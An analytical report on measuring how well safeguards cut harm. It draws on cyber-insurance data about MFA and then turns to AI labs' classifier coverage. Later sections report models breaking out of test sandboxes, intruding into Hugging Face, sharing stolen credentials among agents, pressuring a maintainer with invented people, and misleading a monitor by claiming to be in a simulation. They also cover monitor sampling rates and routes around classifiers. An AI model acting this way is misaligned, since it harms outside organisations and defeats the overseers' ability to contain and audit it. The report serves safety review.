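A signal strength of 2 means that organisations with the control had half as many incidents as those without it. If the control caused the whole difference, its effectiveness is 1 − 1/signal strength, which can be compared with Microsoft's figure.

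Three of the questions were about MFA. Requiring it for remote logins had a signal strength of 1.25, compared with 0.85 for administrators' accounts and 0.84 for the most sensitive data and systems. Answering yes to all three had a signal strength of 1.44, which corresponds to 31% fewer incidents. This figure is the source of the often-repeated claim that broad MFA makes a successful attack 1.4 times less likely.

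The two values below 1 give reason to doubt the method. Taken literally, they mean that organisations with MFA on administrators' accounts had about 18% more incidents. Marsh McLennan interprets this as no discernible effect, and a second login check is unlikely to cause attacks. Either the two groups differed in other ways or the samples were too small to trust. The broker gives neither the number of organisations nor a margin of error. Whatever pushed the value for a useful control below 1 could also have raised or lowered the 1.44.

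Other controls scored higher:

| What the organisation said it did | Signal strength | Lower incident rate | Share that said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically enforces secure settings ("hardening") | 5.58 | 82% | 96% |
| Manages administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 66% | 35% |
| Runs advanced security software on its devices | 2.23 | 55% | 82% |
| Has a security team or contractor monitoring alerts | 2.19 | 54% | 88% |
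| Aims to patch high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 54% | 24% |
| Sends staff test phishing emails every year | 1.76 | 43% | 89% |
| Aims to patch critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 36% | 53% |
| Requires MFA in all three places | 1.44 | 31% | Not given |

The figure for hardening is less reliable than it looks because only 4% of organisations lacked hardening. In a sample of 1,000 organisations with the average incident rate, the figure would be based on about 18 incidents among the 40 without it. Those organisations probably lacked other security measures too, which may account for some of the incidents.

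It is odd that quick patching appears to help less for critical flaws than for less severe ones. Computer Weekly's *Prioritise automated hardening over traditional cyber controls, says report* suggests that attackers exploit critical flaws so fast that a week is too slow. Another explanation is that only the most diligent quarter of organisations aimed to patch less severe flaws within a week, and these organisations were good at the rest of their security too. The results also reflect organisations' targets, not how quickly they actually patched.

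As with premium credits, multiplying these factors together could greatly overstate the benefit, because the analysts tested each control alone and organisations that have one tend to have the others. Multiplying the top five, for example, would make an organisation with all of them appear about 174 times safer than one with none.

### Why protecting accounts protects a company less

MFA protects logins, and many losses don't begin with a stolen login. A rough formula for what it does for a company is:

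reduction in losses = share of losses that begin with a stolen login × coverage × effectiveness

Suppose that half of a company's expected losses begin with a stolen login, and that MFA covers 60% of the logins attackers try and stops 99% of the attacks on those logins. MFA then prevents about 30% of expected losses (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.99). The inputs are invented, but the example shows how Microsoft's 99% and Marsh McLennan's 31% could both be correct. The true reduction could be lower if attackers seek out accounts that MFA doesn't cover.

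Claims data show how large the other routes can be. In Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*, Daniel Woods, a researcher at the insurer Coalition who also led the study of California price filings, estimates that payment fraud makes up about 60% of Coalition's incidents. In payment fraud, an attacker tricks an employee into sending them money. MFA can keep the attacker out of a company's mailboxes, but it can't stop an employee from paying a false invoice that arrives from outside. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* puts financial fraud at about 30% of incidents, so the same control could be worth quite different amounts to the two insurers.

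The attackers may also have differed between the two studies. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) suggests that Marsh McLennan works with large organisations, which attract attackers skilled enough to get past MFA.

Test results can be even further from real losses. Such and colleagues studied Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic controls, using four invented companies. They drew 200 known software flaws at random and found that 137 could affect the companies. The controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those. This is test-level effectiveness, the share of trial attacks that a control stops. Woods and Seymour, who discuss the study, expect outcome-level effectiveness, the reduction in actual losses, to be well below 98.5%. The study assumed that companies install patches on time. Its random draw also differs from real attacks, because attackers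 choose the flaws that suit them and only about 5% of flaws are ever exploited.

A lab's refusal or block rate is an account-level figure, so it doesn't measure how much harm the safeguard prevents at the company level. The two figures can differ even if the requests that get past a classifier are no more dangerous than the rest, because attackers may get the same help elsewhere or do the blocked step themselves. For MFA, the company-level figure was less than a third of the account-level one. That ratio may not apply to AI safeguards, but a block rate alone isn't enough to calculate the right one.

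### Having a control and running it well

In a meta-review, Woods and Seymour compared the results of 18 earlier studies of real organisations facing real attackers, 11 from industry and seven from academia. The studies measured 128 effects in ways too different to average, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top. Reducing the attack surface (the parts of a system that an attacker can reach) came first, and patching quickly came second. They found no single control that solves the problem, and concluded that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control.

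In 2024 this conclusion was largely an inference. Patching and managing attack surface need constant upkeep, and the gap between the MFA results suggested that problems arise when a whole organisation adopts it. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) comes closer to a direct test because it compares better and worse versions of the same control. Each additional 25% of computers running endpoint detection, software that spots and responds to attacks on individual machines, was associated with a 10% lower chance of a breach. At that rate, an organisation running it on all its computers would have about a 27% lower chance of a breach than one running it on a quarter of them. Organisations with phishing-resistant MFA had a 9% lower chance of a breach than those with other kinds.

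These differences are meaningful enough to use in pricing, though smaller than most of the 2023 differences between having a control and not having it. They support the claim that implementation matters, but they don't show that it matters more than having the control. The two reports also cover different years and somewhat different questions.

It has also become harder to measure the value of having MFA, because by 2025, 90% to 100% of organisations in Marsh's data said they had it (Risk & Insurance, *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk*, 2025). When few organisations lack a control, the estimate of its signal strength becomes noisier, but it doesn't automatically shrink, because signal strength compares two rates. Hardening had the highest value of all with 96% adoption. *No MFA, No Policy* (Herzenstein, 2026), written for a company that sells authentication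 products, argues that near-universal adoption pushes MFA's signal strength towards 1, which doesn't follow.

The most pessimistic finding is that Coalition's claims data show no measurable reduction in risk from MFA at the level of the organisation, according to Team Cymru's *Coalition's Daniel Woods on What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Security Controls*. Its explanation is that an attacker may need only one forgotten account without MFA. The same caution applies here, because if nearly every policyholder claims to have MFA, even a large benefit could be hard to detect.

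Data that covers only victims is also a poor measure of how much a control reduces losses. SecurityWeek's *Cyber Insurance Data Gives CISOs New Ammo for Budget Talks* reports claims from manufacturers insured by the company Resilience between March 2021 and February 2026. Badly configured MFA led to 26% of the losses and missing MFA to 8%. These figures can't show whether bad MFA is worse than none, because they don't include how many of the insured manufacturers had each. If 5% had no MFA (an invented but plausible share), their average loss from missing MFA would be about six times the other 95%'s average loss from badly configured MFA. The largest loss in the data also began with misconfigured MFA, so one attack may account for much of the 26%.

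*Quantifying ROI*, a survey that the security company Sophos commissioned, covers 282 claims at 232 organisations, all of which were using MFA when they were attacked. The survey shows that MFA doesn't stop every attack, but it can't show how many attacks MFA stopped, because the organisations where it worked had no claim to report.

### How the comparisons mislead

Careful companies adopt more controls, and they would have fewer incidents anyway, so a control that does nothing can appear to reduce incidents. In a hypothetical example, half of all companies are careful, with a 5% yearly chance of an incident, and half are careless, with a 15% chance. If 80% of the careful companies and 20% of the careless ones adopt a useless control, the incident rate is 7% among adopters and 13% among the rest. The control's signal strength is then 1.86, higher than the 1.44 for broad MFA.

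Woods and Seymour point to data on ransomware victims, in which those with MFA paid the ransom 69% of the time and those without it paid 81% of the time. MFA has no obvious effect on whether a company can recover its files once an attacker has locked them, so the difference is more likely to be because companies with MFA also tended to have better backups and plans.

Self-reported answers, by contrast, usually make a control look less effective than it is. Suppose that MFA halves incidents, from 10% to 5%, but one in three companies that say they use it doesn't have it working. The "yes" group then has a rate of 6.7%, and the signal strength falls from 2 to 1.5. Companies have a reason to overstate their controls, since their answers can affect whether they get insurance and what they pay for it.

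Insurers' own decisions also distort the data. Once an insurer learns that a weakness leads to claims, it turns away companies that have it or makes them fix it, as Seymour and Woods told regulators. The few clients it still accepts without MFA may be ones it considered safe for other reasons. If so, comparing them with clients that have MFA would make MFA look less useful than it is.

Many losses never appear in insurance claims data. Pain and Romanosky (2026) write in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* that only about 10% of small and medium-sized companies worldwide have cyber insurance, and that many attacks go unreported. Even insured companies don't report everything. Woods says a Coalition client that contains an infection by itself may never file a claim. If every company left out the same share of incidents, the ratio between groups would not change. But a company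 that monitors its network closely will notice more attacks and may report more, so good monitoring can appear to cause incidents.

Studies also differ in what they count as an incident. About 1.5% of Coalition's clients have an incident each year, compared with 9.6% in Marsh McLennan's data. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* analysed a Canadian government survey in which 18.0% of businesses reported at least one incident in 2021. A control that prevents many minor incidents but few serious ones would look effective in the survey and ineffective in Coalition's claims.

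Because these biases push in different directions, the 1.44 can't be treated as either a minimum or a maximum for what MFA achieves.

### What a stronger study would look like

If clients with MFA cost an insurer less, it can charge them less without knowing whether MFA is the reason. Seymour and Woods point out that the cause does matter when the insurer offers a discount to get clients to adopt a control, because a careless company that installs MFA for the discount may stay careless. The cause also matters when a lab lowers a risk rating after adding safeguards, because the lab is claiming that the safeguards reduced the risk.

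One improvement is to test many factors at once, as *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025) does with the Canadian survey, which isn't limited to insured businesses. Relatively few factors predicted incidents, although large companies and manufacturers reported more of them. This method can separate the effect of a control from the effect of size or industry, but it can only account for recorded differences, and no survey records how careful a company is.

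Another approach is to compare each company with its own past. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) followed 15 organisations, recorded the date of each change in their controls, and found fewer incidents afterwards. The drop was only 4–9% at financial companies, probably because their security was already strong.

A company's earlier incident rate is a poor comparison when attacks are becoming more common. At-Bay's claim frequency rose by 46% between 2022 and 2024, and by a further 7% in 2025. If a company added a control in 2023 that halved its risk, its incidents would have fallen by only 27% between 2022 and 2024. To correct for this, a study needs a second group of companies that did not add the control over the same period.

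The best way to form that second group is to assign companies at random, as medical trials assign patients, so that both groups include careful and careless companies. Woods and Seymour found no such trial among their 18 studies. Woods explains that no company wants to be in the group without the control, and that a control has no equivalent of a standard drug dose because its effect depends on who sets it up and how.

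An insurer could avoid the first problem by offering the control to every company and choosing at random which companies get it first. It could reduce the second by specifying the set-up and using login records to check which accounts the control covers. It would have to compare the two groups as originally assigned, including companies that never finished installing the control, because leaving those out would bring back the difference between careful and careless companies.

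Such a trial would be large but possible. With a 1.5% yearly incident rate, an insurer would need about 10,000 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction within a year at the 5% significance level. It would expect about 150 incidents in one group and 105 in the other. The insurer Coalition has about 100,000 policyholders. Measuring the effect on the total cost of incidents would take far more companies, because cyber losses are heavy-tailed.

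## Checking where the safeguard does not apply

A trial like that would measure how much MFA reduces incidents on average. It wouldn't by itself show how much of the remaining risk comes from accounts and machines without MFA. With coverage included, the formula for residual risk is:

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − coverage × effectiveness)

The invented model from earlier would cause $500 million of damage a year with no safeguards. Safeguards that are 90% effective and apply to every route by which people reach the model would leave $50 million of that damage. If they apply to only 80% of the routes, they would prevent 72% of the damage (0.8 × 0.9) and leave 28%, or $140 million.

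Coverage also limits how much harm a safeguard can prevent. With 80% coverage, even a perfect safeguard leaves 20% of the harm. If a lab has 95% coverage and 99% effectiveness, about 6% of the harm remains. Raising effectiveness to 99.9% cuts this only to about 5%, while raising coverage to 99% cuts it to about 2%. Coverage matters more at this level, but labs publish far more about how well their classifiers perform than about where they run.

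The formula assumes that attackers stay on the route they started with. Some will switch when a safeguard stops them. If m is the share of the prevented harm that they go on to cause by another route, the formula becomes:

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − coverage × effectiveness × (1 − m))

With 80% coverage and 90% effectiveness, 64% of the harm remains if m is one half, and all of it remains if m is 1. Tests on the covered route would still show 90% effectiveness in both cases. The value of m depends mostly on how hard the uncovered route is to find and enter.

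### Three companies with partial MFA

In July 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack that May. According to Travelers' complaint, the company had stated in its application that it required multi-factor authentication (MFA) for administrators and other privileged users. After the attack, Travelers found that MFA protected only the firewall and not the server that the attackers had hit. The two sides soon agreed to treat the policy as if it had never existed, so no judge ruled on whether the statement was false. Because the company did use MFA on its firewall, it could have truthfully answered yes to a questionnaire that asked only whether it used MFA.

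Ransomware disabled about 80% of the City of Hamilton's network in Ontario in February 2024. In July 2025, the city announced that the attack had cost it 18.3 million Canadian dollars and that its insurer had refused to pay. The policy excluded losses caused by missing multi-factor authentication (MFA), and the city hadn't finished introducing MFA across its departments. In effect, Hamilton was insured only where MFA was already in place. A lab's rating has the same limit if it describes a model "with safeguards on". Even if the rating is correct, it doesn't cover routes without safeguards, and anyone harmed through one still bears the loss.

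The most expensive of the three gaps was at Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the US health system. Andrew Witty, then head of its parent company UnitedHealth, told Congress in May 2024 that criminals had used stolen credentials to enter a remote-access portal that had no MFA. They released ransomware nine days later, and UnitedHealth put the attack's cost in 2024 at about $3.1 billion. The company's policy was to have MFA on systems that outsiders could reach. If it had 1,000 such systems (an invented number) and this was the only one without MFA, its coverage was 99.9%. That percentage would be right for the formula only if attackers chose systems at random.

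### Eleven months without Anthropic's biological classifiers

Anthropic runs classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025, when it first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, citing Anthropic's August Risk Report, reports that about 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated of the attackers the classifiers are meant to stop.

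The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of harmful requests, so reviewers received no sign of a problem. This is worse than an ordinary gap in coverage because a lab that sees no alerts from a group of users may conclude that the group is harmless.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had typed in that period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Of the remaining 440, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers so that the lab can fix the problem. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

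This is fairly good evidence for the 62 transcripts that staff read in full, but weaker evidence for the red-teaming transcripts. A check of 30 of those 378 found nothing bad, but at 95% confidence the rest could still include up to about 34 bad transcripts. The red-teaming transcripts also matter most, because Anthropic concedes that a hostile person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. Harmful questions from that person would have looked like normal work.

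Anthropic's February report had not treated the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk. The company has now revised its February rating for these weapons from "very low" to "low", and writes that the discovery makes it think other, similar problems are more likely. The second conclusion matters more to a reviewer, because the search of old transcripts can show that this gap did little damage but can't reveal gaps that nobody has thought to look for.

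Contractors also caused a smaller breach on the same platforms. A few of them obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, this included the powerful Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed the access within 90 minutes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) sensibly concludes from the two cases that if he heard someone had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them without needing a jailbreak.

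Both cases involved biological safeguards, but a lab could make the same mistake with its cyber classifiers if it uses account type to decide where they run.

### Models that attacked real systems during tests

When a lab turns safeguards off to estimate inherent risk, the test itself creates an opportunity for the model to cause harm without safeguards. The model is told to hack something, and it is often among the newest and least understood. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, all disclosed that models had attacked real systems during such tests.

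OpenAI's case was the largest. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find software flaws and turn them into working attacks, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they got it by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred it might hold the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. The research model did most of this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents (separate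 running copies of the models) used an unsanctioned channel to share tools and stolen credentials during the week of the incident.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge, in which AISI deliberately gave seven models internet access. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but admits that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on a person being careful.

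AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The safeguard's coverage hadn't changed, but the inherent risk of open internet access, which it didn't cover, had grown.

Anthropic's four incidents happened in exercises built by one outside partner. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Mythos 5 published a package of malicious code on PyPI, the site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped when it recognised that the organisations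 were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems, after trying and failing to abandon its task.

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Off on purpose | Off on purpose | Off on purpose |
| Internet access | Blocked, but the models broke through | Open on purpose | Open by mistake |
| Other protections missing | Customers' system prompts; automatic review of risky actions | Monitoring designed to watch the test live | Automatic blocking of risky actions |
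| What led staff to the attacks | Security alert on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended | Security alert on 28 July, three days after the first attack | Searches of old transcripts, up to seven months later |

The classifiers were off in all of these incidents, and both containment and detection went wrong. The incidents show that once a lab turns its classifiers off, the risk depends on how well it contains the model and how fast it notices a problem. They are not evidence that the classifiers customers get are weak.

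Anthropic's discovery was especially slow. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of US Rep. Casar points out that the company began checking its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is better evidence than the first search that there are no more such incidents, at least among the transcripts it kept.

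A general rate of such behaviour is hard to estimate from these cases. The three incidents in Anthropic's first search involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts, while AISI found it in one run in 12. AISI's challenge was harder, and an error in some of its prompts led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed. Impossible tasks seem to have mattered at OpenAI as well. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their unsanctioned channel.

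Newer models may behave better. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But 30% is still far too high to count a model's own restraint as a safeguard. Anthropic is also cautious about the result because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

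### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have stopped the intrusion?

OpenAI emphasises that the models in the Hugging Face incident lacked the safeguards that its customers' models have. It writes that those safeguards "would have detected" the intrusion as unsafe, not that they would have prevented it, and it offers separate evidence for each safeguard.

The evidence for the classifiers is that they would have flagged the models' high-risk ExploitGym outputs. This is believable, since ExploitGym's prompts are open requests for working attacks, and an ordinary customer who made the same request would probably not have got one. But that may not hold for customers with trusted access. The models also misbehaved on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. In May, during training, OpenAI gave one model a spreadsheet to complete that depended on files it couldn't reach, and the model tried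 to break into the internal service to get them. The ExploitGym result doesn't show whether classifiers would catch an attack that begins with an innocent request.

OpenAI's second piece of evidence concerns the software and standing instructions that surround a model in its products. In a test that OpenAI wrote after the incident, these reduced the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task by as much as a hundredfold. "As much as" describes the best case, and OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. Even if the software and instructions did reduce the tendency a hundredfold, that might not have been enough at this scale. Suppose that 5% of 1,200 agents would attack an outside system without them. A hundredfold reduction lowers the expected number of attackers from 60 to 0.6, which leaves a 45% chance of at least one attacker if the agents act independently. Because the agents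 shared what they found, one attacker could be enough.

The third safeguard is a reviewing model, which checks risky actions before they run and blocks them or asks the user. OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. A long intrusion gives the reviewer many chances to catch it. If the reviewer misses one dangerous action in five, and an attack needs ten such actions, the chance of missing all ten is about one in ten million.

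That calculation requires each miss to be independent of the others, and Anthropic has evidence that they may not be. It tested its own newer safeguards on its three main incidents. Its live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and the automatic blocking in its coding product would have stopped two. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident entirely, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor too. When the model's own account can mislead the reviewer, a hundred chances to catch it may be worth little more than one. (Three out of three is also a small sample. A classifier that stops only 37% of such incidents would still get that result one time in 20.)

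OpenAI also recommends the reviewing model to customers, which implies that some don't use it. The model checks only actions that need special permission. For both reasons, it covers less than a classifier that runs on all traffic.

The strongest reason for doubt is that OpenAI detected misuse in June, and its on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run responsible. A security tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and staff had traced it to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the internal service. On 5 July, after the service had failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI writes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more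 than a day before that. That alert would have helped only if the team had acted differently than it did in June. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

So OpenAI has good grounds for thinking that an ordinary customer couldn't have run ExploitGym in this way. It hasn't shown that its production safeguards would have prevented a model from breaking out during some other task. Neither point reduces the risk of the route that failed. Coverage there was zero, so the formula multiplies effectiveness by zero, however effective the safeguards are. OpenAI acknowledges that research workloads often run without production safeguards, and its plan relies mainly on better isolation and monitoring for them.

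### What to ask about each route

A reviewer should first ask for a list of every route to the model and the safeguards that run on each. The February Risk Report shows why the list has to come before the rating. Anthropic had left a platform out of the analysis, so it could not have estimated coverage there correctly.

Internal use is probably the hardest route to assess, though the August Risk Report gives outsiders more detail about Anthropic's monitoring of it than they have for most labs. According to thezvi, who quotes the report at length, one monitor checks every output that includes extended reasoning from the company's most common agent software, and 5% of other such outputs that show signs of tool use. The rate is 0.2% for some of the remaining internal traffic with signs of tool use. If a harmful task takes ten separate steps and the monitor samples each independently, the chance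 of sampling at least one is 40% at the 5% rate, but only 2% at the 0.2% rate. A second stage filters out false alarms, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real problems. Researchers read about 50 cases a week.

These checks happen after the fact, so they can limit harm but won't stop the first harmful action. Some AI use by staff isn't checked at all. In one case that Anthropic disclosed, an employee whose AI use nobody was monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out because the agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident.

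Trusted users have looser safeguards by design. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block hacking tasks, while a small number of trusted partners get Mythos 5 with those safeguards lifted. So a test of Fable 5's classifiers is no evidence about the risk from Mythos 5, which depends on whom Anthropic approves and how well those partners protect their accounts. The same limit applies to OpenAI's trusted access for Astra.

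Some business customers have agreements under which the lab doesn't keep their data. A classifier can still block their harmful requests as they arrive, but the lab can't later search for the ones the classifier missed. Anthropic could investigate its contractor gap only because it still had the raw transcripts. If the same fault had affected customers whose data it deletes, it would have had no transcripts to search.

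| Route | Questions for the lab |
|---|---|
| Internal use | Does the rating include models that only staff use? Which safeguards run on research and training? What share of agents' actions does a monitor see, and can it stop them or only report them? Who must halt a run after an alert, and how quickly? |
| Contractors | Do they get the same classifiers and logging as the public? Who checks their identity? Has the lab sent a harmful test request through each contractor platform to confirm that the classifier blocks it and the log records it? |
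| Testers, inside and outside the lab | When classifiers are off, what contains the model? Has anyone tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment? Who watches the test live? When did the lab last review exemptions that it granted for weaker models? |
| Trusted users | How many people and automated agents have looser safeguards, and which ones are looser? Does the rating include stolen accounts and dishonest staff at approved organisations? What monitoring remains? |
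| Customers whose data the lab doesn't keep | What share of traffic do they account for? Which safeguards work without stored data? If a classifier failed for a month, how would the lab find out, and what could it still examine? |

A lab may have good reason to withhold some of the answers, since a detailed list of the routes its safeguards don't cover would help attackers. It can still give the list to an outside evaluator, and publish how many routes the evaluator tested and on how many a safeguard failed to run.

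## Allowing for attackers who adapt

A list of routes starts to go out of date as soon as the lab draws it up. Attackers look for new routes, copy each other's successes and change how they make money, so a safeguard can become less effective even if nobody changes it. Cyber insurers had this problem between 2018 and 2022, when the spread of ransomware left their prices far too low.

### How ransomware upset the forecast

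Early cyber insurers mostly expected to pay for data breaches. A thief copies customer records, and the company pays for lawyers, letters to customers and perhaps a settlement. The cost depends largely on the number and type of records, the only inputs that Verisk's model used at first. On that basis, a factory with few customer records looked cheap to insure.

Ransomware gangs don't need records they can sell, so any company that can't work without its computers, including the factory, is a worthwhile target for them. The insurers' claims data was accurate, but it covered the theft of records for sale rather than ransomware.

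*Rising Cyberthreats Increase Cyber Insurance Premiums While Reducing Availability*, from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that insurers saw the costs of cyberattacks nearly double between 2016 and 2019, before the worst year. Insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, misjudged their costs most badly. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens* projects that claims and legal defence will eventually cost 37% of premiums for the policies they wrote in 2015, and 129% for those they wrote in 2019.

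The average loss ratio of the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in the United States rose from 44.6% in 2019 to 66.9% in 2020, according to Insurance Journal (2021). The figures come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators. At the 2020 average, an insurer that needs 35% of premiums for its costs would have had its profit wiped out. Individual groups' ratios ranged from 24.6% to 114.1%.

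### Why the recovery doesn't prove that controls worked

Besides raising prices and demanding better security, insurers cut the maximum they would pay. CyberScoop's *Cyber insurance premiums rise as ransomware, hacks continue, GAO finds* reports that they reduced these limits for public bodies and riskier industries, such as health care and education, and added separate limits for ransomware.

The loss ratio barely moved in 2021 and then fell by about a third in 2022. *US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022* (Ayers, 2023) reports the figures for those two years from the broker Aon. The premiums and policy counts below come from NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). The last column is the loss ratio times the premiums, a rough total for insurers' losses.

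| Year | US loss ratio | Premiums, US-based insurers | Policies in force | Implied losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 44.6% | $2.25 billion | 3.3 million | $1.0 billion |
| 2020 | 66.9% | $2.75 billion | 4.0 million | $1.8 billion |
| 2021 | 67% | $4.83 billion | 3.7 million | $3.2 billion |
| 2022 | 45% | $7.26 billion | 3.9 million | $3.3 billion |

Between 2020 and 2022 the loss ratio fell by a third, but implied losses rose by more than three quarters. The ratio improved because premiums grew even faster, to 2.6 times their 2020 level, while the number of policies fell slightly. (The last column somewhat overstates losses in years of fast growth, because insurers earn each premium gradually over the life of the policy. A rough correction still leaves losses up by about 60%.)

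Some of the extra premium bought more coverage, because clients moved from small add-ons to stand-alone cyber policies. Stand-alone policies on their own give a cleaner measure of price. *US Cyber Insurers' Performance Improved in 2022 Amid Favorable Trends* reports that in 2022 premiums for these policies grew 62% and their number grew 32%, so the average premium per policy rose about 23%. If losses per policy stayed the same, that rise would lower a loss ratio of 67% to about 55%. The remaining ten points could come from better controls, but they could also come from lower coverage limits, fewer attacks, or the price rises of 2021, which insurers were still earning in 2022.

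Lower coverage limits are especially easy to mistake for better security. Suppose an attack costs a hospital $2 million, and its insurer has cut the ransomware limit from $2 million to $500,000. The insurer pays 75% less, but the attack does the same harm. Turning away the riskiest applicants has a similar effect, since the attacks on them continue but no longer appear in the insurer's claims. A lab could make the same mistake by treating a fall in detected misuse as a fall in actual misuse.

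Controls probably did help. Among Aon's US clients, average ransom payments fell by 77% in 2024, which NAIC attributes to better controls and negotiation. A company that can restore its files from a backup has less reason to pay. But the number of claims rose by almost 40% in the same year, and gangs had adapted to backups. They now often steal a company's data before locking it and threaten to publish it, which a backup can't prevent.

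The correction was also slow. Most cyber policies last a year, so an insurer that notices a new kind of attack in March can't reprice a January policy until the following January. *Best's Market Segment Report* (2022), from the insurance rating agency AM Best, found that premiums rose 75% in 2021 but the loss ratio fell only modestly, partly because claims rose another 16%. Insurers needed about two years to recover from their mistake, even though they were losing money and could see the claims arriving.

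### What insurers know about AI-assisted attacks

Insurers have seen AI make familiar attacks faster and more convincing. Recamara reports that Moody's found AI had so far amplified known techniques, such as phishing and faked voices or videos, without creating new categories of attack. Cases of payment fraud that used AI to clone an executive's voice rose 37% in 2025, according to FBI figures cited in Insurance Business' *Spy chiefs say AI cyberattacks are months away* (2026).

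Attackers' speed matters because many controls depend on defenders having time to react. According to the regulators' latest figures, summarised in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026), the average time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about ten hours. A seven-day target for patching critical flaws was fast by 2018 standards, but it now falls about six days after the average flaw is first used in an attack.

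AI may also change whom criminals attack. William Altman of CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, says ransomware used to need a team, and paying that team limited how many attacks were worth running (Snape, 2026, *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn*). If AI does the team's work, small companies that weren't worth attacking before become targets. He points to the JADEPUFFER campaign, in which a person chose the target and an AI agent ran the intrusion and the extortion.

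Altman calls this "an early signal to weigh in pricing, not yet a trend of losses". That describes the evidence fairly, but it isn't very reassuring. Moody's doesn't expect fully autonomous, adaptive malware for another three to five years, but after JADEPUFFER and the intrusion at Hugging Face, a reviewer shouldn't rely on having that long.

Garlick (2026) reports in *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* that insurers' early response to Anthropic's Mythos model, in April, centred on policy wording and exclusions, not prices. An exclusion protects the insurer but, like a lower coverage limit, leaves the harm with the client.

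### Why prices fell while the warnings grew

JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon said the tenfold rise in cyber risk had come mainly since the release of Mythos, according to The News International's *Jamie Dimon warns Anthropic Mythos sent AI cyber risk up ‘10-fold’* (2026). He spoke in early October 2026, when the newest price figures were for the second quarter. Prices fell 2% in the United States and 4% worldwide that quarter, according to 吳 (2026) in the Taiwanese news report *AI威脅驟增十倍？*.

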